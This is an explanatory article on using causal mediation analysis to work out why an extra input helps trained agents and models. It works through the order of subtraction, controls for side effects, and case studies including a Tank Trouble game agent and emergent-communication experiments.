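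The direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect, as an example from Pearl shows. A patient takes aspirin only when receiving a certain treatment, and the treatment works only with aspirin. If we give the treatment but withhold the aspirin, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, yet the treated patient recovers. A sensor is similar, because its readings help only an agent whose weights can interpret them. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) says that analysts often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance, but argues that it can carry important information. In the maze, mediated interaction accounts for the whole reading effect.

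Medical researchers can rarely measure natural effects directly because, as Pearl notes, they would have to test the same patients both with and without the treatment. But an experimenter can copy an agent's weights and run the copies on whatever readings are needed, so all four scores are measurable. With the weights as mediator, the split therefore doesn't depend on assumptions about hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome. It does require that the training runs differ only in the channel's content, and that the substitute removes information without doing other damage.

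### The order of subtraction

We could also have gone from V(1,1) to V(0,0) by way of V(0,1), changing the training before the test:

$$V(1,1)-V(0,0) = [V(1,1)-V(0,1)] + [V(0,1)-V(0,0)] = 5 + 0$$

In this order, five points are attributed to training and none to reading, from the same four scores. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but the interaction counts as reading in the original order and as training in this one. The slot effect is 5 in both orders, because a channel has to exist before anything can fill it.

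Pearl proved more generally that the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. For the maze agent, that direct effect is −1, because scrambling the readings of an agent trained on real ones lowers its score by one point. The total effect is therefore 4 − (−1) = 5.

The usual names don't show which order someone has used, so a reported indirect effect is hard to interpret without its formula. Pearl's natural indirect effect leaves out the interaction and comes to 4. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, subtracts in the other order, so his natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. His indirect effect would be 5. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* also counts mediated interaction as part of the natural indirect effect.

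For an extra input, the order that avoids V(0,1) is better, because an agent that has never trained on real readings cannot be expected to use them. V(0,1) also measures different things depending on the substitute used in training. If the channel held scrambled readings throughout training, the agent probably learned to ignore it, and real readings will make little difference. If the channel held zeros, its weights received no training signal, because the update to each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. Those weights are still near their random starting values, so real readings may only disrupt the agent's behavior.

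Suppose this disturbance reduces V(0,1) from 65 to 50. The natural direct effect becomes −15 and the interaction 16, although nothing has changed for the agent that trained with the sensor, whose reading effect is still 1. Splitting the interaction evenly between reading and training would bring the disturbance into both parts.

Pearl has another term that fits the reading effect exactly. A *controlled direct effect* holds the mediator at a value z that we choose and changes only the cause:

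$$\text{CDE}_z = E[Y_{xz}-Y_{x^*z}]$$

In the aspirin example, the controlled direct effect is zero if we withhold aspirin from everyone and positive if we give everyone a dose. The reading effect is the controlled direct effect with the weights fixed at the values that training on real readings produced. Those are the values to choose to learn what this particular agent does with its sensor.

### What else an extra input changes

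A five-point slot effect from scrambled readings needs an explanation, as does a training effect that remains after the readings are removed. An extra input can change a network in several ways that have little to do with the information it gives the finished model.

| Side effect | How it can raise the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters | The channel comes with weights of its own, so the network is larger | A network without the channel, widened to the same number of weights |
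| Noise as regularisation | Varying values make it harder for the network to memorise its training cases | One comparison model trained with noise and another with a constant |
| Extra computation steps | An input that takes up additional positions in a sequence gives the network more processing before it answers | The same number of positions, filled with tokens that have no content |
| Easier optimisation | Training finds a good solution sooner, though the other inputs would have been enough for it | A fixed function of the other inputs in the channel, or longer training for the comparison model |

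Larger networks and extra processing steps usually produce a slot effect, since they are present whatever the channel contains. Language-model researchers use meaningless pause tokens to control for the added computation. Regularisation is harder to assign to one effect because its place depends on the substitute input. Noise in the channel meant for a picture may improve a translation model, and real inputs may help in the same way because they also vary from case to case. This benefit appears in the slot effect if the substitute varies as much as the real input. If the substitute is a row of zeros, the benefit is missing from V(0,0) and appears in the training effect instead. Training one comparison model with zeros and another with scrambled readings shows how much the split depends on the substitute.

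Easier optimisation can also appear in either part. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) shows how it can happen without any new information. In the experiment, agents learning simple control tasks received extra numbers appended to their observations. A second network computed these numbers from the current state, which the agents already saw in full, and the numbers did not affect the game or its rewards.

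In the Pendulum task, the agent observed three numbers and the channel added two. Agents learned better when the second network had random, fixed weights than when the channel held only zeros. Lu and colleagues removed the channel to check whether the difference came from the way it altered the network's starting weights. Agents without the channel did about as well as those with zeros. The slot effect in Pendulum was therefore close to zero when the slot held zeros and positive when it held random features.

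The same state always yields the same two random features, so they are not noise. They restate information the agent already has in a form that happened to make the task easier to learn. Because they carry information about the state but add none to the other inputs, they are a useful control for the claim that an input helps because of the new information in it.

Lu and colleagues proved that the effect depends on how the agent stores what it learns. One kind of agent keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and message, with all entries for a state starting out equal. Because each state always comes with the same message, the agent updates only one entry per state, and that update doesn't change any other entry. The content of the messages therefore makes no difference to its behaviour. In a neural network, states share weights, so learning about one state changes the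 response to others.

Agents learned faster when the second network was trained to help them, and did far worse than agents given zeros when it was trained to hinder them. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, updates from the early and late parts of a game reinforced each other in the helped agents and worked against each other in the hindered ones. The helpful network even did better than a channel carrying the outputs of an already trained policy, which are close to the right answers, so the information that would be most useful to read is evidently not always what helps a network learn most.

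A second theorem by Lu and colleagues supports training the comparison model for longer as a control. If a learning method is guaranteed to reach the best policy, it will still reach it with such a channel attached, so the channel can only change how long this takes. If the comparison model catches up after more training, that suggests the input made learning faster. If it never catches up, the result is inconclusive, because ordinary networks have no such guarantee and can get stuck.

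Other sources of the training effect need their own controls. To test whether the agent gained from a better critic, the experimenter can give the real input to the critic alone, as in the asymmetric methods, and see how much of the gain remains. To test whether real readings led the agent into more instructive situations during practice, the experimenter can train a comparison agent on the games played by the agent with the sensor.

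### Decompositions of real gains

*Graph neural networks* classify linked items, such as research papers, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. In some data sets, every link has a type, such as "written by" or "cites". *Are Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks Truly Effective for Node Classification?* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) examines whether these types help when added as an extra input, and if so, how.

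Yang and colleagues used one network design throughout, with separate weights for each type of link. On one version of ACM, a collection of research papers, it scored 82.30 with the types erased, 88.65 with typed links added to the untyped ones, and 93.21 with the original typed links alone. These scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes, with a maximum of 100. The original typed links beat the untyped ones on all 21 data sets, though on one the score rose only from 97.75 to 98.47.

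More types mean more weights, so the gain might have been a slot effect. To test this, Yang and colleagues assigned the links at random to the same number of types, 100 times for each data set, and trained the same network design on each version. Some random versions scored below the network without types, so the extra weights are not enough to explain the gain. But a few came close to the original types or slightly exceeded them. The best of the 100 scored well partly by luck, but some arbitrary ways of sorting links may also work as well as the real one.

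The mediators in this study are properties of the graph rather than trained weights. Yang and colleagues compared the untyped graph with the graph after typed links were added. From a list of candidates, they kept the properties that changed when the links were added and whose change was associated with better scores. Two properties met both conditions. *Homophily* is the degree to which neighbours belong to the same class, and *local–global discrepancy* is the difference between the mix of classes around an item and the mix in the whole graph. The total effect was 0.058, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

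| Mediator | Effect through the mediator | Remaining direct effect | Share through the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | 0.028 | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| Local–global discrepancy | 0.019 | 0.039 | 32.8% |
| Both together | 0.041 | 0.017 | 70.7% |

The separate effects add up to 0.047, more than the joint effect of 0.041, so the mediators overlap. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which also covers several mediators, adds a residual interaction term to the sum in such cases. For the graph study, this term would be about −0.006.

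The 70.7% depends on much stronger assumptions than the maze agent's split does. Yang and colleagues set the link types themselves, but they only measured homophily and discrepancy, which changed along with several other properties of the graph. The figure is causal only if no other property both varies with these two and affects the score. The screening only partly guards against such a property. For example, the variety among an item's neighbours rose by 78%, but its correlation with improvement, 0.31, was not statistically significant. If the correlations are across the 21 data sets, one would have to exceed about 0.43 to be significant at the usual level, so the screening could easily have missed a moderate influence.

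Both surviving mediators also use the items' true classes, which puts them close to the outcome, because a method that combines neighbours can more easily classify an item whose neighbours share its class. Yang and colleagues write out both orders of subtraction but report only one mediated effect for each mediator, so the size of the interaction is unknown. They also did not change the link types given to a finished network, so V(1,0) is missing and the gain cannot be divided between reading and training.

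In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) obtained all four scores for a different kind of gain. They studied *hybrid reasoning models*, language models that can either write out a long chain of reasoning before answering or answer directly. Further training in the direct mode makes the direct answers more accurate. Liu and Honavar asked how much of this improvement comes from the model using, in direct mode, the reasoning behaviour it already had in the other mode. In their analysis, the cause is the change in weights and the mediator is a state inside the model.

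To measure that state, they averaged the original model's internal values at one layer in each mode and took the difference. This gives a direction that leads from direct answering towards reasoning, and a model's position along it is their measure of engagement in reasoning. Further training usually moved the direct mode towards reasoning. Liu and Honavar could undo the move by subtracting it from the trained model's internal values at every generated token, or reproduce it in the original model by adding it. They tested three models and three training methods on 120 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, after 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the accuracies were:

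| | Original engagement | Engagement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.178 | 0.273 |
| Trained weights | 0.349 | 0.472 |

Liu and Honavar split the total gain of 0.294 into three parts. The trained weights keep a gain of 0.171 when engagement returns to its original level, the shift in engagement adds 0.095 to the original model, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining 0.028.

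The order matters here too. Undoing the shift in the trained model removes 0.123, or 42% of the gain, while reproducing it in the original model yields 0.095, or 32%. Across the nine trained versions that both improved and moved towards reasoning, the share ranges from 42% to 79% when we undo the shift and from 28% to 73% when we reproduce it. Over all 15 versions in the analysis, the two estimates differ by an average of 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. They are fairly close because the original model could already reason, so its weights respond to the shift, whereas an agent trained on scrambled readings has no such ability to use.

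Percentages can also mislead when total gains differ. The version with the 79% share lost 0.121 when Liu and Honavar undid its shift, almost the same as the 0.123 lost by the version with the 42% share. The 79% share is larger because that version's total gain was only 0.153.

Several checks suggest that the losses were not just damage from altering the model. Moving the trained Qwen3-8B by a comparable amount in a random direction lowered its accuracy only from 0.472 to 0.455. Two versions had shifted away from reasoning during training and become less accurate, and undoing the shift made them more accurate. The intervention also caused more answers to get stuck in repetition, but 91% of the loss remained when Liu and Honavar counted only answers that ended normally.

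The estimate also depends on how one resets the mediator. Subtracting the shift changes a model's average engagement but still lets engagement vary from token to token. Fixing engagement at the original average for every token is closer to the formal definition of setting a mediator. Over the 15 versions, average accuracy fell from 0.304 to 0.226 with subtraction and to 0.240 with the fixed value. Fixing the value also produced more repetition.

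Their split assumes that the intervention changes engagement and little else, and that a single direction captures the reasoning behaviour. If some of that behaviour lies outside the direction, its contribution will be part of the remaining 0.171. Liu and Honavar therefore do not treat the remainder as a new ability to answer without reasoning.

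## A game agent given short-term predictions

Jiang ran both a retraining comparison and a test-time intervention in his Tank Trouble study. In the retraining comparison, an extra input raised the agent's win rate against one opponent by more than nine points. The intervention on the trained agent changed about five choices in nine thousand. The gain and the intervention concern different paths through the network, so these results don't show that the agent benefits from predictions it hardly uses.

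### The dodge score

In Tank Trouble, two tanks drive through a random maze and fire bullets that bounce off the walls. The game runs at 25 frames a second, and a round lasts up to 30 seconds (750 frames). The agent picks one of nine movements (forward, back or neither, combined with left, right or neither) and decides whether to fire, which makes 18 possible actions.

The extra information is a *dodge score* for each movement. A simulator holds that movement for H = 24 frames, just under a second, without firing, and assumes that the opponent keeps its controls where they are. The score for movement m is

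$$\phi_m = \begin{cases}\min(d_{\min}/8,\ 1) & \text{if the tank survives}\\ -1+0.5\,e/H & \text{if it dies after } e \text{ frames}\end{cases}$$

where d_min is the smallest distance between the tank and any bullet, in maze cells. In one recorded state, two movements led to death after two frames and scored −1 + 0.5 × 2/24 = −0.958. The other seven scored between 0.036 and 0.065, so the tank survived each of them with a bullet passing within about half a cell. When no bullet is in flight and the opponent is not firing, all nine scores are 1.

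The scores cover safety over the next second but leave out everything else that matters in a duel, such as getting into position to shoot.

### Three routes into the agent

Jiang compared three ways of supplying the scores. *Read* feeds them into the layers that the actor and critic share. *Act* adds a multiple of each movement's score to the actor's preference for that movement. *Learn* uses the scores only as a training target.

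The actor computes a number called a *logit* for each action, and actions with higher logits get higher probabilities. For movement m, with f marking whether the tank fires, the logit is

$$z_{m,f} = w_{m,f}^{\top}\,h(o, v\phi) + c_{m,f} + \alpha\,\phi_m$$

Here h is the output of the shared layers, o is the ordinary observation, w is a set of weights, and c is other biases that every version of the agent has. Read sets v to 1, which feeds the scores into the shared layers. Act turns on the last term, whose multiplier α is a single learned number. Read+Act does both, and the comparison agent, Base, does neither.

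Learn turns the scores into target probabilities, in proportion to exp(φ/0.3), and penalises the actor for departing from them. In the recorded state, each deadly movement gets a target of about 0.5% and each of the others gets 13% to 15%. The penalty therefore steers the agent away from the two deadly movements, but it also pushes the agent to choose almost evenly among the other seven, even if one of them sets up a winning shot. After training, the Learn agent doesn't need the scores.

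All versions started from one agent that had already trained for about 405 million steps, and each trained for 4.2 million (about 1%) more. The new input weights and α had no influence at the start, so the Base, Read and Act agents behaved identically at first. Half the training games were against Laika, a program with hand-written priorities, and half were against Killfield, which simulates its options 36 frames ahead. Neither opponent learns. Each version had three training runs, and each finished agent then played 2,000 games against Laika and 1,000 against Killfield, always taking the action with the highest logit.

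### What each route gained

The table gives average win rates in per cent and, in brackets, 95% intervals for the gain over Base, calculated from the three runs.

| Route | Against Laika | Gain | Against Killfield | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.3 | | 51.3 | |
| Read | 75.8 | +9.53 (3.5 to 15.5) | 58.6 | +7.30 (6.6 to 8.0) |
| Act | 67.0 | +0.73 (−3.4 to 4.8) | 53.5 | +2.23 (−4.8 to 9.2) |
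| Read+Act | 77.1 | +10.77 (7.2 to 14.4) | 60.9 | +9.63 (4.2 to 15.1) |
| Learn | 61.3 | −5.0 (−11.3 to 1.3) | 50.0 | −1.3 (−3.4 to 0.8) |

Most of the intervals are wide because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. A 95% interval from three runs extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, instead of the usual two. The interval for Read against Killfield is narrow partly by luck. The three differences were 7.6, 7.3 and 7.0 points, but with 1,000 games per agent, chance alone should give such differences a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The intervals also cover only further training of this one agent, and a different starting agent might respond differently.

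Even so, the evidence for Read is fairly good. Read also did better against two later agents from the same project that had not appeared in this training, winning 20.4% and 18.1% of its games against them, compared with 13.6% and 11.6% for Base, 14.2% and 13.1% for Act, and 12.5% and 9.2% for Learn. So Read had not merely learned the weaknesses of Laika and Killfield, although the two new opponents are closely related to the agent itself.

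Base keeps the nine input slots but fills them with zeros, so Read's gain over Base can't come from merely having the slots. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar control for agents that read predictions while playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Agents with predictions solved 85% of the levels, and a standard network solved under 60%. The control network, which had the same design as the full agent but received copies of the current picture instead of predictions, did far worse than the full agent. Both controls show that the benefit depends on what the input contains, but not whether the finished agent uses that information.

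Learn's poor result is weak evidence against training targets in general, since Jiang chose the strength of the penalty from a single short trial. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) got much better results from training targets with MuZero, an agent that searches through possible futures before it moves. They trained versions that used the search for different purposes and scored them on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full agent. A version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Using deeper search only for training targets raised the median to 68.5. Also using it to choose moves during training raised the median to 90.3, still without search at test time. MuZero's targets may have helped so much more than Learn's because they reflect estimates of long-run reward, whereas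 Learn's reflect one second of safety.

### Switching off the bias

For the intervention, Jiang collected 9,216 states from games and computed each trained agent's policy in every state with and without the direct bias αφ, keeping the weights fixed. In the three Read+Act agents, removing the bias changed the top action in only 4 to 6 of the 9,216 states, and the average total variation between the two policies was about 0.0006.

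The nine scores still reached the shared layers throughout this test, so the intervention measures sensitivity to the bias, while the large gain came from the input. Adding the bias to Read gained only 1.23 points against Laika and 2.33 against Killfield, and both intervals include zero. The tiny sensitivity to the bias is therefore consistent with its small and uncertain gain. The test cannot show whether the Read agents follow their input closely or ignore it. To find out whether a gain comes from using an input, an experimenter has to intervene on the route through which the gain came.

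In 58% of the states, all nine scores were equal, so the bias raised every logit by the same amount and left the probabilities unchanged. Even among the other 3,860 or so states, only five choices (0.13%) changed.

### When an added bias cannot change the choice

Suppose action k has the highest logit before the bias is added. Adding a bias δ leaves k on top exactly when, for every other action b,

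$$z_k+\delta_k > z_b+\delta_b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z_k-z_b > \delta_b-\delta_k$$

The right-hand side is at most the difference between the largest and smallest bias. If k leads every other action by more than that, the bias cannot change the choice. In Tank Trouble the difference is |α|(max φ − min φ), which is at most 2|α| because the scores lie between −1 and 1. In the recorded state it is 1.023|α|. For a given movement, firing and not firing receive the same bias, so the bias cannot affect the choice between them.

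A bias can shift the policy's action probabilities without changing which action is most likely. This matters in training, when the agent samples its actions from the policy.

In the Read+Act agents, the bias hardly affected the top action or the probabilities. Jiang suggests that the agent's preferences may already be strong, that the shared layers may already supply the same information, or that the safest movement may often differ from the one that wins. The experiments do not test these explanations.

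### Scrambling one route or all of them

Jiang also trained three Read+Act agents with a shuffled bias, in which each movement always received the score of the same other movement. These agents won 77.2% of their games against Laika and 60.4% against Killfield, almost the same rates as the agents with the correct bias.

It may still matter which score goes with which movement. The shared layers still received the scores in the right order, and training could reduce α until the shuffled bias did no harm. The interval for the difference against Laika also runs from −6.5 to +6.3 points, so the comparison would miss a sizeable effect. A better test would shuffle the bias in the Act agents, where the scores enter only through the bias.

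The shuffled version of Learn comes closer to this, because Learn gets scores only from the target. Agents trained on shuffled targets won 59.7% against Laika and 50.9% against Killfield, while those trained on correct targets won 61.3% and 50.0%. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues' agents gained a great deal from correct explanations and nothing from shuffled ones. In Tank Trouble, the agent seems to have learned little of value even from the correct targets, and the penalty may have disturbed an already trained policy.

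Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, used a shuffle that left no correct copy. The extra information was a *knowledge graph*, a list of facts such as "key opens door", and most of the tasks required the agent to fetch a key and open a door in a small grid world. The graph could supply extra input features, forbid actions that it marked as irrelevant (a mask), or generate small rewards for progress during training (shaping). The score was the area under the learning curve, which is higher when an agent learns sooner. With 30 runs per condition, the averages on the main task were:

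| | Correct graph | Shuffled graph |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Shaping | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The average without a graph was 0.39. Shuffling therefore removed all of the mask's gain and most of the gain from shaping, and both drops are well beyond chance. Syed trained separate agents on the shuffled graphs, so this is evidence about what the benefit depends on, but it does not test how a finished agent uses the graph. Shaping only affects training, so an agent can benefit from it without having any input to use.

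The routes also rank differently in the two studies. Input was the best single route in Tank Trouble, but Syed's input features scored only 0.43. Those features repeat information the agent already has, such as whether it is carrying the key. The dodge scores contain the result of simulating bouncing bullets, which the Tank Trouble agent would otherwise have to work out. The rankings probably differ more because of the information provided than because of the route, so neither is likely to hold for extra inputs in general.

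A mask is in effect a bias of minus infinity, so the agent's preferences cannot overcome it. With a complete and correct graph, Syed's mask blocked 26.2% of actions but never one the agent needed. When the three most important facts were false, it blocked only 13.4% of actions overall, but it blocked 81.6% of the opportunities to pick up the key or open the door, and no agent learned the task. A wrong mask was worse than no mask. False facts did little harm when used for shaping, which cannot forbid an action.

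Syed also tried a softer mask that subtracts a fixed penalty from the logits, much as Act adds a bonus. By the margin condition, an agent can still choose a penalised action if it prefers it strongly enough. When the graph contained only one of the three important facts, the share of successful runs rose from 0.30 under the hard mask to 0.47 under the soft one. With all three facts, it fell from 1.00 to 0.89, because the soft mask also gives weaker guidance when the graph is right.

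### A few choices in thousands

Five changed choices in 9,216 is a rate of 0.054%. The game's timing implies that the agent chooses an action every frame, so in a full round of 750 frames we would expect

$$750 \times \frac{5}{9216} \approx 0.41$$

changed choices, or about two in every five rounds. This is a rough estimate, because many of the states are neighbouring frames from the same games, some come after a tank has already died, and many rounds end early.

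This number limits how much the bias can change the win rate. If two copies of an agent, one with the bias and one without, play the same game with the same random events, they behave identically until their first different choice, so their win rates can differ by at most the share of games in which at least one choice differs. That share is at most 41%, because an average of 0.41 choices change per game. This tiny sensitivity is therefore compatible with no effect on the win rate, with the one or two points that Read+Act gained over Read, and with much larger effects.

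Large effects are possible because a few choices often decide the outcome. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) replaced some of the choices made by trained game agents with a default, repeating the previous action. They ranked states by how much the agent's own choice mattered, based on which replacements led to failure. The agents often did about as well as before, or only slightly worse, when they took the default action in 90% of states. When the researchers ranked states by frequency instead, the simplified agents did badly. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the pole is usually near upright, but the important choices come when it is about to fall.

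*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. The researchers sampled several alternative next actions at each of 294 points in the searches and let the agent finish from each one. At over half of the points, the choice of action made almost no difference to the final reward. At about 10% of them it made a large difference, with the reward's standard deviation above 0.4.

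The agent also tended to be less certain what to do at the decisive points. A small bias can only change a choice when two actions have nearly equal logits, so the few choices it changes in Tank Trouble might include some that matter. Or the logits might be close because both movements are equally good. Comparing whole games played with and without the bias could settle this, but action probabilities alone cannot.

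### The missing experiments

An experimenter could test whether the Read agents use their input by keeping their weights fixed, replacing the nine scores with scores from other states, and playing whole games. If the win rate against Laika fell from 75.8% to about 66%, close to Base, most of the gain would come from reading the scores. If it hardly fell, most of the gain would come from training. The experimenter could also swap the scores of safe and deadly movements within a state. An agent that follows the scores' content would then steer into the bullet.

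In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) ran a whole-game test of this kind on a small network that decides how long a game-playing program should plan before each move. They set the trained network's inputs to zero one at a time. In Tetris, the average score fell from 44.0 to 33.2 without the planner's internal features, but stayed at 44.0 without its estimate of the position's value. In Pac-Man, hiding the game itself from the network raised the average from 2,245.6 to 2,379.2. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages. Zeros can also disturb a network for reasons other than the missing information, so for Tank Trouble it would be better to substitute realistic scores than zeros.

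A second experiment would give the scores only to the critic. Ebi and colleagues' result on extra signals permits this. The scores would have to enter after the layers the critic shares with the actor, or they would reach the actor too. If the agent still won about nine points more than Base against Laika, better value estimates would be enough to explain Read's gain.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, carried out the full crossed design with agents that play the board games Gomoku and Go. A rule-based module directed the agent's search towards urgent moves, and they switched it on or off separately in training and in testing. They then measured how often the agents answered a threat that required an immediate defence:

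| | Module on in testing | Module off in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, trained with module | 100% | 26.3% |
| Gomoku, trained without | 100% | 13.8% |
| Go, trained with module | 99.6% | 33.8% |
| Go, trained without | 99.4% | 0.6% |

In Gomoku, agents trained with the module kept a gain of 12.6 points after it was removed, while 73.7 points depended on having it at test time. In Go, the figures were 33.2 and 65.8. The module works even for agents that never trained with it, because it restricts the search directly and the network doesn't have to interpret anything. Li and colleagues scored single positions, so the figures don't measure how many more games the agents would win.

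For Jiang's Read agents, only two of the four win rates exist. Against Laika, V(1,1) is 75.8 and V(0,0) is 66.3. Splitting this 9.5-point gain into a reading effect and a training effect requires the missing V(1,0), the win rate of the trained Read agents when they are given uninformative scores.

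## Agents that send each other messages

Researchers also train teams of agents that send each other messages. For the receiving agent, a message is an extra input, like the dodge scores in Tank Trouble, but produced by another learning agent. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found that most papers in the field reported higher scores for teams with a message channel than for teams without one, often with examples of which messages the agents sent in which situations. Neither the higher scores nor the examples show directly that the receiver responds to what a message contains.

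### Signaling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two conditions for communication. An agent shows *positive signaling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows *positive listening* if some message from another agent changes its behavior compared with a blank message. An agent that shows positive listening therefore uses the message, in the sense of the earlier sections, whereas positive signaling concerns only the sender. For example, a chess player who mutters each move before making it shows positive signaling even if the opponent can't hear.

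One measure of signaling is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

$$\text{SC}=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Here p(a, m) is the share of games in which the agent sends m and then takes action a. The sum is zero if the message gives no information about the action. With two equally common actions, the sum reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693, when the message always reveals the action.

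In their survey, Lowe and colleagues found only one measure designed to detect listening, *instantaneous coordination*. It applies the same formula to one agent's message and the other agent's action, counted over many games. The measure can miss real listening. Suppose the sender always announces its move truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. If the rewards change at random from game to game, so does the best reply, and over many games each announcement is followed by each reply equally often. The measure is then zero, although the receiver acts on every message. Two agents that ignore each other could also produce a positive value by reacting to something they both see, although Lowe and colleagues rate a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening.

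### Games with random payoffs

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on simple matrix games. Two agents each choose an action at the same time, and a table for each agent gives its reward for every pair of choices. Before each round, the program fills both tables with numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, and both agents see both tables. One agent sends a message, the other sees it and sends one back, and then both act. Messages have no direct effect on the rewards, but the agents' interests partly overlap, so each can benefit from knowing what the other will do. The tables were 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages.

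The agents didn't learn to communicate when the tables stayed the same in every round, but they did signal when the tables were random. In the 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.202, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen messages. An agent with two messages would score about 0.2 if each message pointed to the right action 80% of the time. In plots of the learned policies, one agent also seemed to announce its next move.

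Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents whose messages never arrived. Throughout training, the program replaced each message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so the original could not influence anyone. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Training | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
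| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The rewards hardly changed either. The agents earned 1.43 with delivered messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones in the 2×2 games, 1.63 and 1.60 in the 4×4 games, and 1.12 and 1.13 in the 8×8 games. These differences are well within the margins of error, so the agents did not measurably benefit from receiving the real messages.

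### How far a message moves the receiver

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). It uses the same formula as speaker consistency, but a is now the receiver's action, and the probabilities come from an intervention. In each test game, the program holds the payoffs fixed, gives the receiver every possible message in turn, and records its action probabilities:

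$$p(a,m)=\pi_{\text{receiver}}(a\mid o,m)\;\pi_{\text{sender}}(m\mid o')$$

Here o is what the receiver observes and o′ is what the sender observes. The program computes the mutual information within each game and then averages over games, so a receiver whose best reply varies with the payoffs still counts as listening.

By this formula, the influence is zero when the message makes no difference. But the minimum values Lowe and colleagues report are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of messages. Their figures evidently include a constant, ln M for M messages, so only the amount above ln M measures listening.

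| Payoff table | Minimum (ln M) | Average influence | Excess | Games within 2% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The 2% margin is wider than it looks because it is 2% of a number that consists mostly of the constant. In the 2×2 games, it allows an excess of 0.028. With two equally likely messages, the probability of an action could be 39% after one and 61% after the other and still stay within the margin. Some of the 89.3% of games may therefore include a modest response, and the response was larger in the remaining tenth. In the 8×8 games, though, the average excess is zero to three decimal places, while speaker consistency is highest.

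The formula also weights each message by how often the sender would send it. If a sender always sent the same message in a given game, CIC would be zero even if the receiver would follow any other message. CIC therefore measures how much the messages in use affect the receiver, which is narrower than the definition of positive listening.

Other researchers have used influence as a training target. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) describes an agent trained to send messages that shift another agent's policy. Without that target, learning was slower and final performance was worse in some tasks.

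### Signals that nobody needed

The low figures for separate networks in the table of speaker consistency suggest that most of the signaling comes from sharing layers between the action and message outputs, as the standard agents do. The action output is linear, so the agent can choose well only if the last shared layer separates games that call for one action from games that call for another. A message output attached to that layer will then tend to produce different messages for the two groups, even if its weights are random, which is why the untrained message output also scored high.

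Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated games, where they used a different learning method and each agent remembered the last five rounds. Speaker consistency in the 2×2 games was 0.169 with delivered messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks.

The messages contained information about the sender's next move, but the receivers made little use of it. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the opponent's action from either a receiver's inputs or the last layer of its network. Leaving out the opponent's message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy. The messages were redundant because the payoff tables, which both agents see, already allowed the same prediction.

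The size of the weights did not show this. If all the weights applied to a message are zero, the message cannot affect the receiver. In these agents, however, those weights were about as large as the weights applied to the payoffs.

### When is a higher reward enough?

Despite these findings, Lowe and colleagues maintain that if adding a channel raises the reward, this is sufficient evidence of both signaling and listening. Their experiments do not test that claim, since every agent in them had a channel.

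Agents with a message channel can earn more reward than agents without one even if they learn nothing new from each other. Some of the gain may be a slot effect, meaning that extra inputs help even when they add no information. Lu and colleagues' Pendulum agents, for instance, learned better with extra inputs that only restated what they already observed. Messages from a teammate with the same view could supply such inputs. Messages can also improve training but have no influence on the finished agents.

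In some designs, a channel might also raise the reward even if no agent uses its teammates' messages. Pina, Artaud and De Silva (2024), in *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that share no weights. In such a team, the receiver's errors cannot adjust the sender's network, so the part that produces messages would never learn. They therefore gave each agent its own message as an additional input, so that its own errors train the message network. But that network then also becomes an extra stage in the agent's own processing, which might itself improve the reward. They also tested whether larger networks could make up for the lack of a channel, and concluded that agents do not always need communication and that comparisons must take network size into account.

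To support a claim that agents use the messages they receive, an experimenter needs to compare their team with one that has the same channel and network size but was trained on scrambled messages. After training, the experimenter also needs to test the original team by giving its receivers messages from other games.

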